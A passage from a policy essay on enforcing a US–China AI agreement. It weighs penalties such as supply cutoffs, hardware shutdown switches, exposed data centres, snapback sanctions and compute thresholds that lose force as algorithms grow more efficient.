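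The remaining penalties would have to be ones that other parties can carry out themselves. They could stop supplying chips and chip-making equipment, close their markets, or suspend some of their own obligations. Stopping supplies would have less effect on a country with its own chip industry. Suspending obligations could restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Hardware could make a penalty work without the accused state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Even a secure switch would be dangerous, since a rival could use it in a crisis or steal the means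 to operate it. When a monitoring device can also enforce the rules, Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve enforcement. This makes abuse harder but brings back the problem of the veto.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario relies on a physical version of this threat, with each country's new data centres placed where the other can reach them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that these exposed sites could invite seizure, sabotage or rapid destruction during a false alarm. This objection is strong because nuclear deterrence is more stable when both sides' weapons can survive an attack, and exposed data centres give each side a reason to act first.

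### Objections to automatic consequences

Critics can object that a rule written years earlier will take effect in a situation its drafters did not foresee. This is a good reason to automate only steps that governments can reverse, but a weaker reason to leave everything to discretion, because governments left to decide for themselves have often waited years to act.

Automatic penalties can also weaken diplomacy. While the snapback countdown was running, the Europeans could offer Iran a delay in exchange for concessions. Once the sanctions returned, the Europeans could no longer threaten to reimpose them. A penalty that grows in stages leaves something to bargain over. For example, the accused state could be required to shut down another 5 percent of its declared chips for each week it refused access.

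A fixed trigger also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a permitted run of 10²⁵ operations could achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁵ today. Their draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. With a two-member Council, either country could restore the old limit by withholding its consent. Keeping the lower limit in place until the Council agreed to raise it would solve that problem, but it would give a single official a great deal of power over two rival governments.

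Friedman objects more broadly that rules do not remove the need for trust, because the parties still have to trust the standards of evidence and the people who settle disputes. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back. A thirty-day procedure could start the same way, at a few declared commercial sites and with suspension as the heaviest automatic penalty. The parties would learn how often lawful work triggers it before applying it to anything military.
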